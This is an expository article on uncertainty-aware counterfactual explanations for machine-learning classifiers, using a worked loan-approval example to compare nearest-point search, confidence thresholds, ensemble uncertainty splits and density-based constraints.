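# Uncertainty-aware counterfactual explanations: keeping counterfactuals where the model is confident and the data support it

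## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why is the nearest one often a poor one?

A counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, explains a single decision by a machine-learning model. It is an altered version of the input that the model assigns to a different, chosen class. For example, a bank's classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) denies a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that the classifier would have approved it if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the method its usual form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a similar loan example. They wanted counterfactuals to help the person understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what to change to get a different result next time. None of this requires her to know anything about the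 model's internals, which may include millions of weights.

At the time, the three authors held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the GDPR gives "a genuine right to an explanation" to a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court added that a national court could accept, as sufficiently clear, information on how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is the information a counterfactual contains.

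Many variations would change the result, so the usefulness of that information depends on which one the bank picks. The usual choice is the smallest, but this is often a poor choice because the smallest change that flips a model's output can easily produce a profile that few or no real people resemble, where the output rests on extrapolation.

### One applicant, many counterfactuals

Suppose the bank's model uses two features of an applicant, income ($x_1$) and years in the current job ($x_2$). Both are in standard units, so zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. The model is a logistic regression, and its log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of denial) are

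$$x_1 + x_2 - 2.$$

The bank approves applicants whose log-odds are zero or higher, which means a probability of at least 0.5. An applicant who is average on both features is at (0, 0). Her log-odds are −2, which gives a 0.12 probability of approval, so the bank rejects her.

Her input is the *factual*, the original input whose prediction needs explaining, and "approve" is the *target class*. A counterfactual has *validity* if the model assigns it to the target class. Here every point on or beyond the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is valid, so the other properties are used to choose among these points.

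*Proximity* is closeness to the factual. *Sparsity* means changing few features: (2, 0) changes only income, whereas (1, 1) changes both features. *Actionability* is whether the person could make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) sort features into three kinds in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*: those a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance; those they cannot set but can influence, such as a credit score, which moves when they pay their debts regularly; and those that cannot change, such as a birthplace. *Plausibility* is how likely the counterfactual is under the true distribution of inputs in the target class or, roughly, whether approved applicants like this exist.

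Plausibility and actionability are different properties, though easily confused. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a landlord in Boston who wants to know why a model predicts that his house is unlikely to sell for $300,000. The same house in New York is a realistic counterfactual, but it does not help him because he cannot move his house. Conversely, Karimi and colleagues point out that a person can take a series of feasible steps and end up with a combination of features that hardly anyone has. Schut and colleagues also want counterfactuals to be unambiguous, which rules out a house that one buyer would value above $300,000 and another below. They link realism to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, and ambiguity to aleatoric uncertainty,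 which comes from noise or overlap between classes.

### Explaining a model and advising a person

An applicant who is refused a loan may ask why the bank turned her down or what she can do to get the loan. Karimi and colleagues rephrase the first question as "what profile would have led to receiving the loan" and the second as what actions would have led her to develop that profile. Advice that answers the second question is called *algorithmic recourse*.

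The first question can be answered with the model alone, by changing each input feature independently of the others and observing the output. Answering the second also requires knowing how changing one feature affects the others. If the applicant's best route to higher pay is a new employer, then raising $x_1$ resets $x_2$, and there may be no course of action that leads to (1, 1). Recourse therefore requires a causal model of the features, which observational data alone cannot determine. For this reason, most papers answer the first question, and some then treat the answer as advice.

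Data support, meaning the presence of enough training examples near a point, matters for both explanation and advice, but more for advice. A counterfactual in an empty region still correctly describes the model, which would output "approve" for those numbers, and someone debugging the model might want exactly that. As advice it is seriously defective, because the applicant may spend years reaching a profile for which the bank has no evidence either way. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) consider lack of support a defect in explanations too. They give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation based on no existing medical cases would be useless and possibly dangerous.

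### How the search works

Wachter and colleagues look for the counterfactual $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $x$ is the factual, $f$ is the model with its weights held fixed, and $y'$ is the desired output. The first term is a prediction loss, which is zero when the model's output at $x'$ equals the target. The second is the distance from the factual. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to the distance, and because it can grow without limit, any remaining gap in the prediction can be penalised as heavily as one likes. One solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Any optimiser that can train the network will work, since the procedure is ordinary training except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. The search can get stuck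 in local minima, so one starts it from several random points and keeps the best result.

For the loan model, let $f$ be the log-odds, set the target to 0, and use the squared straight-line distance for $d$. With $\lambda = 1$ the solution is (0.67, 0.67), where the probability of approval is 0.34 and the applicant would still be refused. With $\lambda = 10$ the solution is (0.95, 0.95), where the probability is 0.48. As $\lambda$ grows, the solution approaches (1, 1), which is a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the applicant and has an approval probability of 0.5.

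A second way to write the problem drops $\lambda$ and makes the target class a condition:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x') = y^{+},$$

where $\hat f$ returns a class and $y^+$ is the target class. Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *CONFEX*, use this version as their baseline. For models built from linear pieces, which include decision trees and many neural networks, an exact solver returns the nearest valid counterfactual whenever one exists. Gradient descent on the first version may miss it or stop at a worse one.

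In the constrained version, the nearest valid point must lie on the decision boundary, the surface where the model's output switches class (or at the first permitted value past it, if features come in whole steps). Any point strictly inside the approval region could be moved slightly closer to the applicant and still be valid, so it cannot be the nearest. The boundary runs through both crowded and empty parts of the feature space, and the search returns the nearest valid point regardless of how much data lies around it.

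The distance function can take the data into account, but only weakly. Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. A feature that varies widely can then change more for the same distance, and summing absolute changes tends to favour solutions that leave most features unchanged. But the correction treats each feature separately, so it cannot account for two ordinary values that seldom occur together. If the features have equal spreads, every point on the boundary between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is equally near the applicant, so a pay rise alone and a longer time in the job alone are rated the same, regardless of how common each resulting profile is in the bank's records.

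The paper's own test shows how badly an uncorrected distance can go wrong. It used a small network trained to predict first-year law-school grades from earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. The goal was to find changes that would bring a student's predicted result to the average. With plain squared distance, the counterfactuals gave race, which can only be 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When race was forced to be 0 or 1, one student with a grade average of 2.7 needed 8.4, and another went from 3.7 to −1.6. Scaling each feature by its spread changed those two figures to 2.9 and 3.5. Impossible single values are thus fairly easy to get rid of, but unlikely combinations are harder.

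### The same problem as the adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A well-known case is a turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Searching for an adversarial example, like searching for a counterfactual, means looking for the smallest change to $x$ that moves the model's output to another class. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derived conditions under which popular methods for finding the two are equivalent, and bounded how far apart their solutions can otherwise be.

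People disagree about what, if anything, separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, locate the difference in what the features mean to a person, since an income means something and a single pixel does not. Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, point to different aims, since an attacker wants a change nobody notices and an explainer wants a short list of changes that someone could act on. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, seems to give a better answer, which is that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A classifier that never erred would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered into a similar-looking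 9.

The formula does not include the true label, so an algorithm that minimises distance cannot distinguish a real 9 from a 3 that the model misclassifies as a 9. For images, Freiesleben expects it to return mostly misclassified inputs. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of all pixel combinations, and training images of different classes lie far apart. The model must still assign one of a few labels to everything in between, so the nearest input with another label is very probably of a kind absent from the training data. He expects this to be less of a problem for tabular data with a few meaningful features, where models extrapolate better and the features depend on one another in simpler ways.

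Laugel and colleagues also found problems on small tabular data sets. Around each input, they sampled points no farther away than the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They checked whether the sampled points that the model put in that other class could be connected to any such training example without crossing a decision boundary. Between 29% and 81% of inputs, depending on the data set and classifier, had at least one unconnected pocket nearby, an artefact of the model with no training example behind it. Some of these pockets were tiny. On the iris flower data, 41% of inputs had a pocket, but the pockets held on average only 0.05% of the sampled points of the other class. On criminal-recidivism data, the average was 27%, which is too large to dismiss easily.

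Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 data sets and concluded that the Wachter search and the related method CADEX produce closer counterfactuals that may fall in regions with little data. On tasks with a numerical output, however, the Wachter search gave more plausible results than the only other method they tried, so the nearest counterfactual is not always a bad one.

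### Why asking for more confidence need not help

The obvious fix is to require more than a change of class. If (1, 1) is on the edge of the approval region, requiring an approval probability of 0.9 will move the counterfactual well inside that region, but not necessarily towards real approved applicants.

Suppose that the approved applicants in the bank's records cluster around (3, −0.5), which means they have high incomes and slightly less than average time in the job, perhaps because they got their pay rises by changing employer. A probability of 0.9 means log-odds of 2.20, so the new condition is $x_1 + x_2 = 4.20$, and the nearest point that meets it is about (2.10, 2.10).

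| Point | Probability of approval | Distance from the applicant | Distance from the cluster's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), nearest valid point | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.50 |
| (2.10, 2.10), nearest point at 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| (2, 0), higher income only | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.12 |
| (3, −0.5), the cluster's centre | 0.62 | 3.04 | 0 |

The stricter threshold of 0.9 doubles the distance the applicant must travel and leaves her farther from the people the bank has approved. Greater confidence therefore need not mean better data support. The point (2, 0) is closer to her than (2.10, 2.10) and much closer to the cluster, yet the model is less confident about it. The threshold even excludes the centre of the cluster, where the model's probability is only 0.62.

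This happens because the model's probability depends only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. As the required probability rises, the nearest counterfactual moves outward along the diagonal. It comes closest to the cluster at the point (1.25, 1.25), where it is still 2.47 away, and then moves farther off. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a built-in assumption of linear models that predictions become more certain farther from the boundary, even where data are sparse. Nonlinear models can have the same problem. Bilkhoo and colleagues show a neural network on two-dimensional data for which simply requiring a confident prediction pushed the counterfactual past the boundary into an area with no data points nearby.

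The loan figures were chosen to illustrate the problem. If the approved applicants had clustered around (2, 2), the 0.9 threshold would have produced a counterfactual close to them. But the model's formula would be the same in both cases, so no threshold on its output can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires either a separate description of where the approved applicants are, or a classifier whose confidence falls where examples are sparse.

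## What does it mean for a model to be uncertain about a counterfactual?

A bank's classifier can give an altered loan application a 50% chance of approval for two different reasons. The bank may have records of many such applicants and have approved about half of them, or it may have no such records, in which case the 50% reflects only ignorance. The first case is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which more examples of the same kind do not remove, and the second is *epistemic uncertainty*, which more information does remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Nobody can predict which way up a fair coin will land, however often they have tossed it. Someone who knows no Swahili is equally unable to say whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but could find out from a dictionary.

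A single probability cannot show whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Someone who knows that a coin is fair puts the probability of heads at 0.5, and so does someone who thinks every bias is equally likely. They differ only in the range of biases they consider possible. Measuring epistemic uncertainty therefore requires a range of models that fit the data and a way to compare their outputs.

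### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on the same task. Suppose it has $M$ members, and member $m$ assigns the input $x$ a probability $p_m(y \mid x)$ of belonging to class $y$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these predictions. The usual split is then

$$\text{total} = H(\bar p), \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}.$$

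$H$ is the entropy in nats, which for two classes is $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when the classes are equally likely. The total is also called the *predictive entropy*. The epistemic part is zero when all members give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. It measures how much we would learn about which member is right from seeing the true label.

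There are several ways to obtain the members:

- **Deep ensembles.** One trains the same network on the same data several times, typically five, from different random starting weights. Each run ends in a different solution of similar accuracy, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.
- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. If one leaves it on afterwards and feeds in the same input repeatedly, each pass uses a different random subset of units and counts as one member.
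- **Bayesian neural networks.** Training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of one value for each. Every set of weights drawn from it is a member. The exact distribution is out of reach for networks of any useful size, so practitioners approximate it.

Dropout takes much less computation than a deep ensemble because it needs only one trained network, but its members tend to be more alike. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, attribute this similarity to such approximations usually exploring the area around a single solution, whereas separately trained networks often reach several.

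Now take four candidate counterfactuals for the rejected loan applicant, and an ensemble of two members.

| Candidate | Members' approval probabilities | Mean | Total (nats) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.201 | 0.487 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| D | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0 |

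For B, the members' entropies are 0.056 and 0.347, which average 0.201. The average prediction is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.688, so the remaining 0.487 is epistemic. A and B have the same mean and predictive entropy, so a method that uses only the average prediction can't distinguish them. But both members place A close to the line between approval and denial, while they give opposite predictions for B.

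Suppose candidate D, which has the best figures in the table, lies far from every applicant in the bank's records. Both members of the ensemble are then extrapolating, and they happen to do it in the same way. The epistemic figure is therefore zero, which doesn't reflect the lack of nearby data.

### What the two figures are supposed to say about a counterfactual

Schut and colleagues link realism to low epistemic uncertainty and lack of ambiguity to low aleatoric uncertainty, which makes A ambiguous, B unrealistic and C a good counterfactual.

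Their argument for realism starts from Bayes' rule. A counterfactual $x'$ is plausible for the target class $y'$ if $p(x' \mid y')$ is high, and

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto p(y' \mid x')\, p(x').$$

The classifier's output estimates the factor $p(y' \mid x')$. The factor $p(x')$, which is how common such inputs are overall, would normally require a separate model of the data. Schut and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty in its place, arguing that a Bayesian classifier's epistemic uncertainty is low near the training data and rises away from them. They cite experiments in which this held for deep ensembles, but it is an empirical tendency, and D illustrates an exception. Because they link both properties to uncertainty, they use total uncertainty as their measure, and their search lowers it simply by raising the probability of the target class.

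Aleatoric uncertainty is more directly linked to ambiguity. If every ensemble member gives a point a probability near 0.55, they all place it where the classes overlap, and a person who saw it could reasonably assign it to either class.

Sokol and colleagues adopt the same mapping and require a plausible counterfactual to have epistemic uncertainty close to zero. They see this as an advantage over methods that stick to previously observed data, because those methods in effect treat an unusual profile as impossible, while a limit on epistemic uncertainty treats it only as improbable.

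Uncertainty can also be measured at the factual, where it helps decide whether to offer a counterfactual. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) withhold any explanation when epistemic uncertainty at the factual is high, because the model has too little data there for an explanation to be relevant. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, they offer a counterfactual, since an input in a region of mixed classes usually has a close neighbour of another class. In their experiments, the higher the aleatoric uncertainty at the factual, the shorter the distance to the counterfactual, although high aleatoric uncertainty is still a defect at the counterfactual itself.

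### The estimate depends on which models one allows

Candidate D is easy to produce with the loan model. Suppose an applicant starts at (0, 0) and raises both features equally, so that she moves along the points $(t, t)$. Suppose too that the bank's records along this line stop at $t = 1$. Three models fit them about equally well, with these log-odds of approval:

- the original linear model, $2t - 2$
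- another linear model, fitted to a slightly different sample, $1.8t - 1.9$
- a curved model, $2t - 2 - 0.5\,t(t-1)$

Between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ the models' probabilities never differ by more than 0.04. At (5, 5) the linear models give 0.9997 and 0.9992, while the curved one gives 0.12. An ensemble of the two linear models has a total uncertainty there of 0.005 nats, almost none of it epistemic. An ensemble of the original model and the curved one has a total of 0.686 nats, of which 0.50 is epistemic. The point and the records are the same in both cases, so the increase comes from replacing a linear model with the curved one.

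Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example in two dimensions, where every linear rule that fits the data puts a new point in the positive class. If quadratic rules are also allowed, some of the rules that fit put the point in the positive class and others put it in the negative. In general, more restrictive assumptions lead to less uncertainty.

The linear ensemble could still be right. If approval depends on the sum of the two features, the linear models extrapolate correctly and their confidence at (5, 5) is justified. We can't tell from the records, because they stop at (1, 1). Low epistemic uncertainty means that the models under consideration agree, and if all of them are too simple, they can agree on a wrong answer. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to measuring epistemic uncertainty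 by the spread of a model's own predictions, because the spread leaves out any error the predictions share.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the choice of features. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. The extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty, but it tends to raise epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs needs more data. A loan counterfactual can therefore be ambiguous just because the bank never recorded applicants' debts.

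### Neural networks far from their data

Many neural networks share the linear model's overconfidence despite their flexibility. In a ReLU network, each unit outputs either zero or a value that rises linearly with its input, so the whole network is piecewise linear. It divides the feature space into finitely many regions, and within each region the score of every class is a linear function of the network's input.

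*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region where the network is linear and never leaves it. From there on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows linearly with distance, so the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, pushes the probability of one class towards 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have exactly the same slope in any region, a condition that an ordinary trained network is very unlikely to violate. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction, does not prevent the overconfidence because the gap still grows without limit.

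The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It also matters little for the nearest counterfactual, which sits on the decision boundary. It matters more for a search that rewards high probability, because the search can often raise that probability by moving outward.

Ulmer and Cinà extended the analysis to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. Under a similar condition on the slopes, both the predictive entropy and its epistemic part settle at fixed values as a feature grows without limit, but these values need not be low. Each member usually ends up near probability 1 for some class. If all members favor the same class, the outcome is candidate D. If two members favor opposite classes, with probabilities of, say, 0.999 and 0.001 for the same class, the epistemic part is 0.685 nats, close to the maximum. An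 ensemble therefore flags an empty region only where its members extrapolate differently. On a toy data set of two interlocking half-moons, an ordinary ensemble and a dropout model both had wide, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. The effect was weaker for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, in which the influence of each training point fades with distance, do return to nearly equal class probabilities far from all the data. For ordinary networks, Valdenegro-Toro describes deep deterministic uncertainty, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's training examples in the network's internal features and treats low density under these distributions as high epistemic uncertainty. The method needs only one network, and by construction its estimate depends on where the training data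 lie.

Distance in a network's feature space reflects the data only as the network represents them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network represented the dogs much like cats, because it had never needed the features that separate the two. A distance measure in that feature space scored 0.537 at separating dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

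### Probability, agreement, density and neighbours

Papers on counterfactuals often call a point "well supported" or "low in uncertainty", which could mean that the model gives it a high probability of the target class, that the members of an ensemble agree about it, that the density of the data is high there, or that enough training examples lie nearby. These properties often occur together, but for any two of them, one can hold without the other.

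| Properties | A case with one but not the other |
|---|---|
| High probability and agreement | Candidate A: the members agree on 0.55 |
| High probability and high density | An ordinary photograph of two objects, each with its own label: images like it are common, but the probability is split |
| High probability and nearby examples | The loan profile (2.10, 2.10): a probability of 0.9, far from the approved applicants |
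| Agreement and high density | The loan profile (5, 5): two linear models agree where there are no applicants |
| Agreement and nearby examples | A real applicant with an exceptional income and thirty years in her job: every model rightly approves her, but the records hold nobody like her |
| High density and nearby examples | The most typical profile at a bank with only 200 records |

The applicant with the exceptional income is rare but real. A rule that requires counterfactuals to lie in dense regions or have near neighbours would reject her profile, although it is realistic and the prediction is correct. Such a rule keeps counterfactuals out of empty regions but also excludes some real people. The feature values alone do not distinguish her from candidate D.

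The small bank shows that density reflects the share of applicants near a point, while support is the number of records there. Suppose the two loan features are independent and normally distributed, and a neighbour is any applicant within 0.1 standard deviations. At the centre, where density is highest, about 0.5% of applicants are neighbours, so a bank with 200 records can expect one. Three standard deviations from the centre, density is 90 times lower, but a lender with a million records can still expect about 56. With many features, the densest point can be atypical. If there are a hundred independent normal features, the densest profile is average on all of them, yet nearly every record lies about ten standard deviations from it. Li and colleagues likewise point out that a region of high density can contain very little of the probability.

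They also measured how often classifiers assign high probability to unfamiliar images. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they chose the confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, over 60% of unfamiliar images passed it too. By contrast, ordinary ImageNet photographs with several valid labels had unusually high uncertainty. Detecting images from a different source is a harder test than most counterfactuals pose, since a counterfactual search starts from a real input and stays fairly close to it. But a counterfactual method that relies on the classifier's confidence also assumes that high confidence means the input is familiar, and that assumption failed here.

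Agreement among models also becomes a less reliable sign of familiarity as the amount of familiar data grows. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited data of the usual kind, the range of models that fit shrinks to almost nothing, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, even for inputs unlike anything in the data. In their test with three classes of image, adding training examples made a Bayesian classifier worse at spotting unfamiliar inputs. A bank that doubles its records of ordinary applicants may therefore get lower epistemic uncertainty at (5, 5) without having seen any applicants there.

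Wizgall and colleagues found, using real measurements, that disagreement between models can detect unusual inputs that distance from the training data misses, though the signal was weak. They trained models on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty could identify red ones. Distance alone did this almost perfectly. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, which made distance nearly useless, with a score of 0.54. A deep ensemble still scored 0.67 because its members disagreed more about the red wines' unusual combinations of features. Two other methods had estimated uncertainty best among the white wines, but their estimates hardly changed for the red ones.

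### Can one separate the two kinds in practice?

The formulas always return two numbers, but both may measure the same thing. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews earlier comparisons in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. The two were about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human labellers disagree. If that held generally, there would be little basis for using epistemic uncertainty to judge realism and aleatoric uncertainty to judge ambiguity.

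A correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not prove that a method fails to separate them, because the true quantities may be correlated as well. Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from known families of functions with known noise, so they could calculate the correct value of each uncertainty. Across 17 estimation methods, rank correlations between the estimated and correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to indicate whether a counterfactual is realistic, was therefore harder to estimate.

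When epistemic uncertainty was defined as the variance among plausible functions, the correct values of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42. An ordinary deep ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they did not exaggerate the relationship. Under a stricter definition that also counts the predictor's own error, most methods produced estimates that were too strongly correlated. The earlier concern thus seems somewhat overstated, but these experiments covered only numerical outputs, and most counterfactual methods explain classifiers.

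*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a model designed to keep epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty apart. The epistemic estimate is the variance across an ensemble, and the model learns the aleatoric estimate separately. The epistemic estimate tracked prediction errors, while the aleatoric estimate followed the ambiguity of the input and was nearly identical for right and wrong predictions. This suggests that some of the entanglement comes from calculating both estimates from the same few probabilities.

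Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the entropy formulas by themselves force a link between the aleatoric and epistemic figures. With $M$ members, some combinations of the two are impossible whenever the aleatoric part is below $\ln 2 / M$, which is 0.347 nats for two members and 0.139 for five. When the members are very confident, the aleatoric part must exceed the epistemic part. In their image experiments, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest networks but rose when members were added. The aleatoric figure was often better than the epistemic one at detecting classes the networks had never seen.

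This limit affects counterfactuals in particular, because a search usually ends where the model is confident. If the average probability of the target class is 0.95, the total uncertainty is 0.199 nats however much the members disagree. With two members, the epistemic part can be at most 0.036, which happens when one gives 1 and the other 0.90. With five, it can reach 0.086, when four give 1 and one gives 0.75. A search that already requires a probability of 0.95 therefore finds low epistemic uncertainty at every point it accepts, including points far from the data. With a small ensemble, the range of possible values is so narrow that these points are hard to tell apart.

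## Can a separate model of the data keep the search in dense regions?

A search that uses only the outputs of classifiers can end at a point that no training example resembles, even when several classifiers agree there. The direct remedy is to fit a second model that estimates where the data lie, and to forbid or penalise everything outside. The constrained search for the nearest counterfactual then gains one more condition:

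$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x') = y^{+} \ \text{ and } \ p(x' \mid y^{+}) \ge \delta.$$

Here $p(x' \mid y^{+})$ is the density of the target class at $x'$, and $\delta$ is the lowest density allowed. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) takes this formulation from Artelt and Hammer, who modelled each class as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) components. The density condition then requires $x'$ to lie inside an ellipse around the centre of one component. A solver searches each ellipse in turn and keeps the counterfactual closest to the original input.

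Suppose the approved loan applicants form one round component centred at (3, −0.5), so the ellipse is a circle. If its radius is 1, the nearest valid point inside it is about (2.09, −0.09), which is 2.09 from the applicant instead of 1.41. The advice changes from "raise your income a little and stay longer in your job" to "raise your income a lot", which is how the bank's approved applicants qualified.

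If the approved applicants have a spread of one unit in each direction, this circle leaves out 61% of them. Wielopolski and colleagues set $\delta$ at the median density of the training examples, so about half of the real examples would fail their test too.

### The density of which data?

Some methods use the density of all the data instead of the density of the target class. *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) states its problem this way. But a point can be typical of the whole population because it is typical of the class the person is trying to leave. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms raises the valuation above that threshold. The altered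 house is close to the housing stock as a whole, but its floor area is still that of a cheaper house.

In the loan example, suppose nine in ten of the bank's records are rejected applicants, spread around (0, 0) with the same spread as the approved ones. The overall density is then twice as high at (1, 1) as at (2.09, −0.09), but the density of approved applicants is 14 times lower. A penalty on low overall density would keep the counterfactual among the rejected applicants.

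### The nearest counterfactual as a most probable point

Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, gives a probabilistic reading of distance minimisation that shows where a density term would fit. Kinjo defines a distribution over candidate counterfactuals,

$$p(x' \mid x, y^{+}) \propto \exp\bigl(-\eta\, \ell(f(x'), y^{+}) - d(x, x')\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $\eta$ sets its weight. The mode of this distribution, its most probable point, is the $x'$ that minimises $\eta\,\ell + d$. That is the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with $\eta$ in the place of $\lambda$. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the best guess of someone whose only prior belief is that small changes are more likely than large ones. The prior is $\exp(-d)$, which for squared distance is a bell curve around the applicant, and Kinjo is explicit that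 it does not describe how the data arise.

What follows is an inference from the formula, since Kinjo leaves a version that uses closeness to the observed data to future work. If one multiplies the prior by the data density $p(x')$, the mode minimises

$$\eta\,\ell(f(x'), y^{+}) + d(x, x') - \log p(x').$$

A minus-log-density penalty thus amounts to a prior belief that counterfactuals should look like the data. If $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\eta = 1$, then $\exp(-\ell)$ is the classifier's probability of the target class, and by Bayes' rule its product with the overall density is proportional to the target-class density. The penalty can then use the overall density, provided the classifier's probabilities are right. If the search instead treats the target prediction as a hard constraint, the penalty has to use the target-class density.

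Others already use penalties of this form. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) minimises $\tfrac12\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 - \beta \log p$ along the decision boundary, with the density measured in the model's internal features. Applying the same formula directly to the two loan features, with the density of approved applicants, gives these results:

| Weight $\beta$ on the density | Counterfactual | Distance from the applicant | Distance from the cluster's centre |
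|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | (1.58, 0.42) | 1.64 | 1.69 |
| 1 | (1.88, 0.13) | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| 3 | (2.31, −0.31) | 2.33 | 0.71 |

A search with a density penalty always returns a compromise between density and its other goals, whereas a density threshold is either met or not. But the penalty keeps pulling the counterfactual towards the peak of the density even when the data already support it well.

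Kinjo's own experiments suggest that, without the density term, the search can favour safer points that are farther from the data. In a ten-feature simulation, direct minimisation gave a point at distance 1.47 that still met the target in 54% of cases after small random disturbances. A risk-averse rule, which picked the candidate with the smallest average loss in the worst 10% of disturbances, gave a point at distance 3.25 that met the target 97.5% of the time. But this point was also farther from the data, with an average distance of 3.25 to its 20 nearest training points, against 2.21 for the first point. These results come from one run with one starting point.

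### Reconstruction error and prototypes

Density is hard to estimate when there are many features, so several methods use a substitute, such as the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and rebuilds the input from the code. After training, it rebuilds inputs similar to its training data well and other inputs badly. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adds the squared reconstruction error $\gamma\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}(x')\rVert^2$ to the search objective to steer the search away from inputs the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

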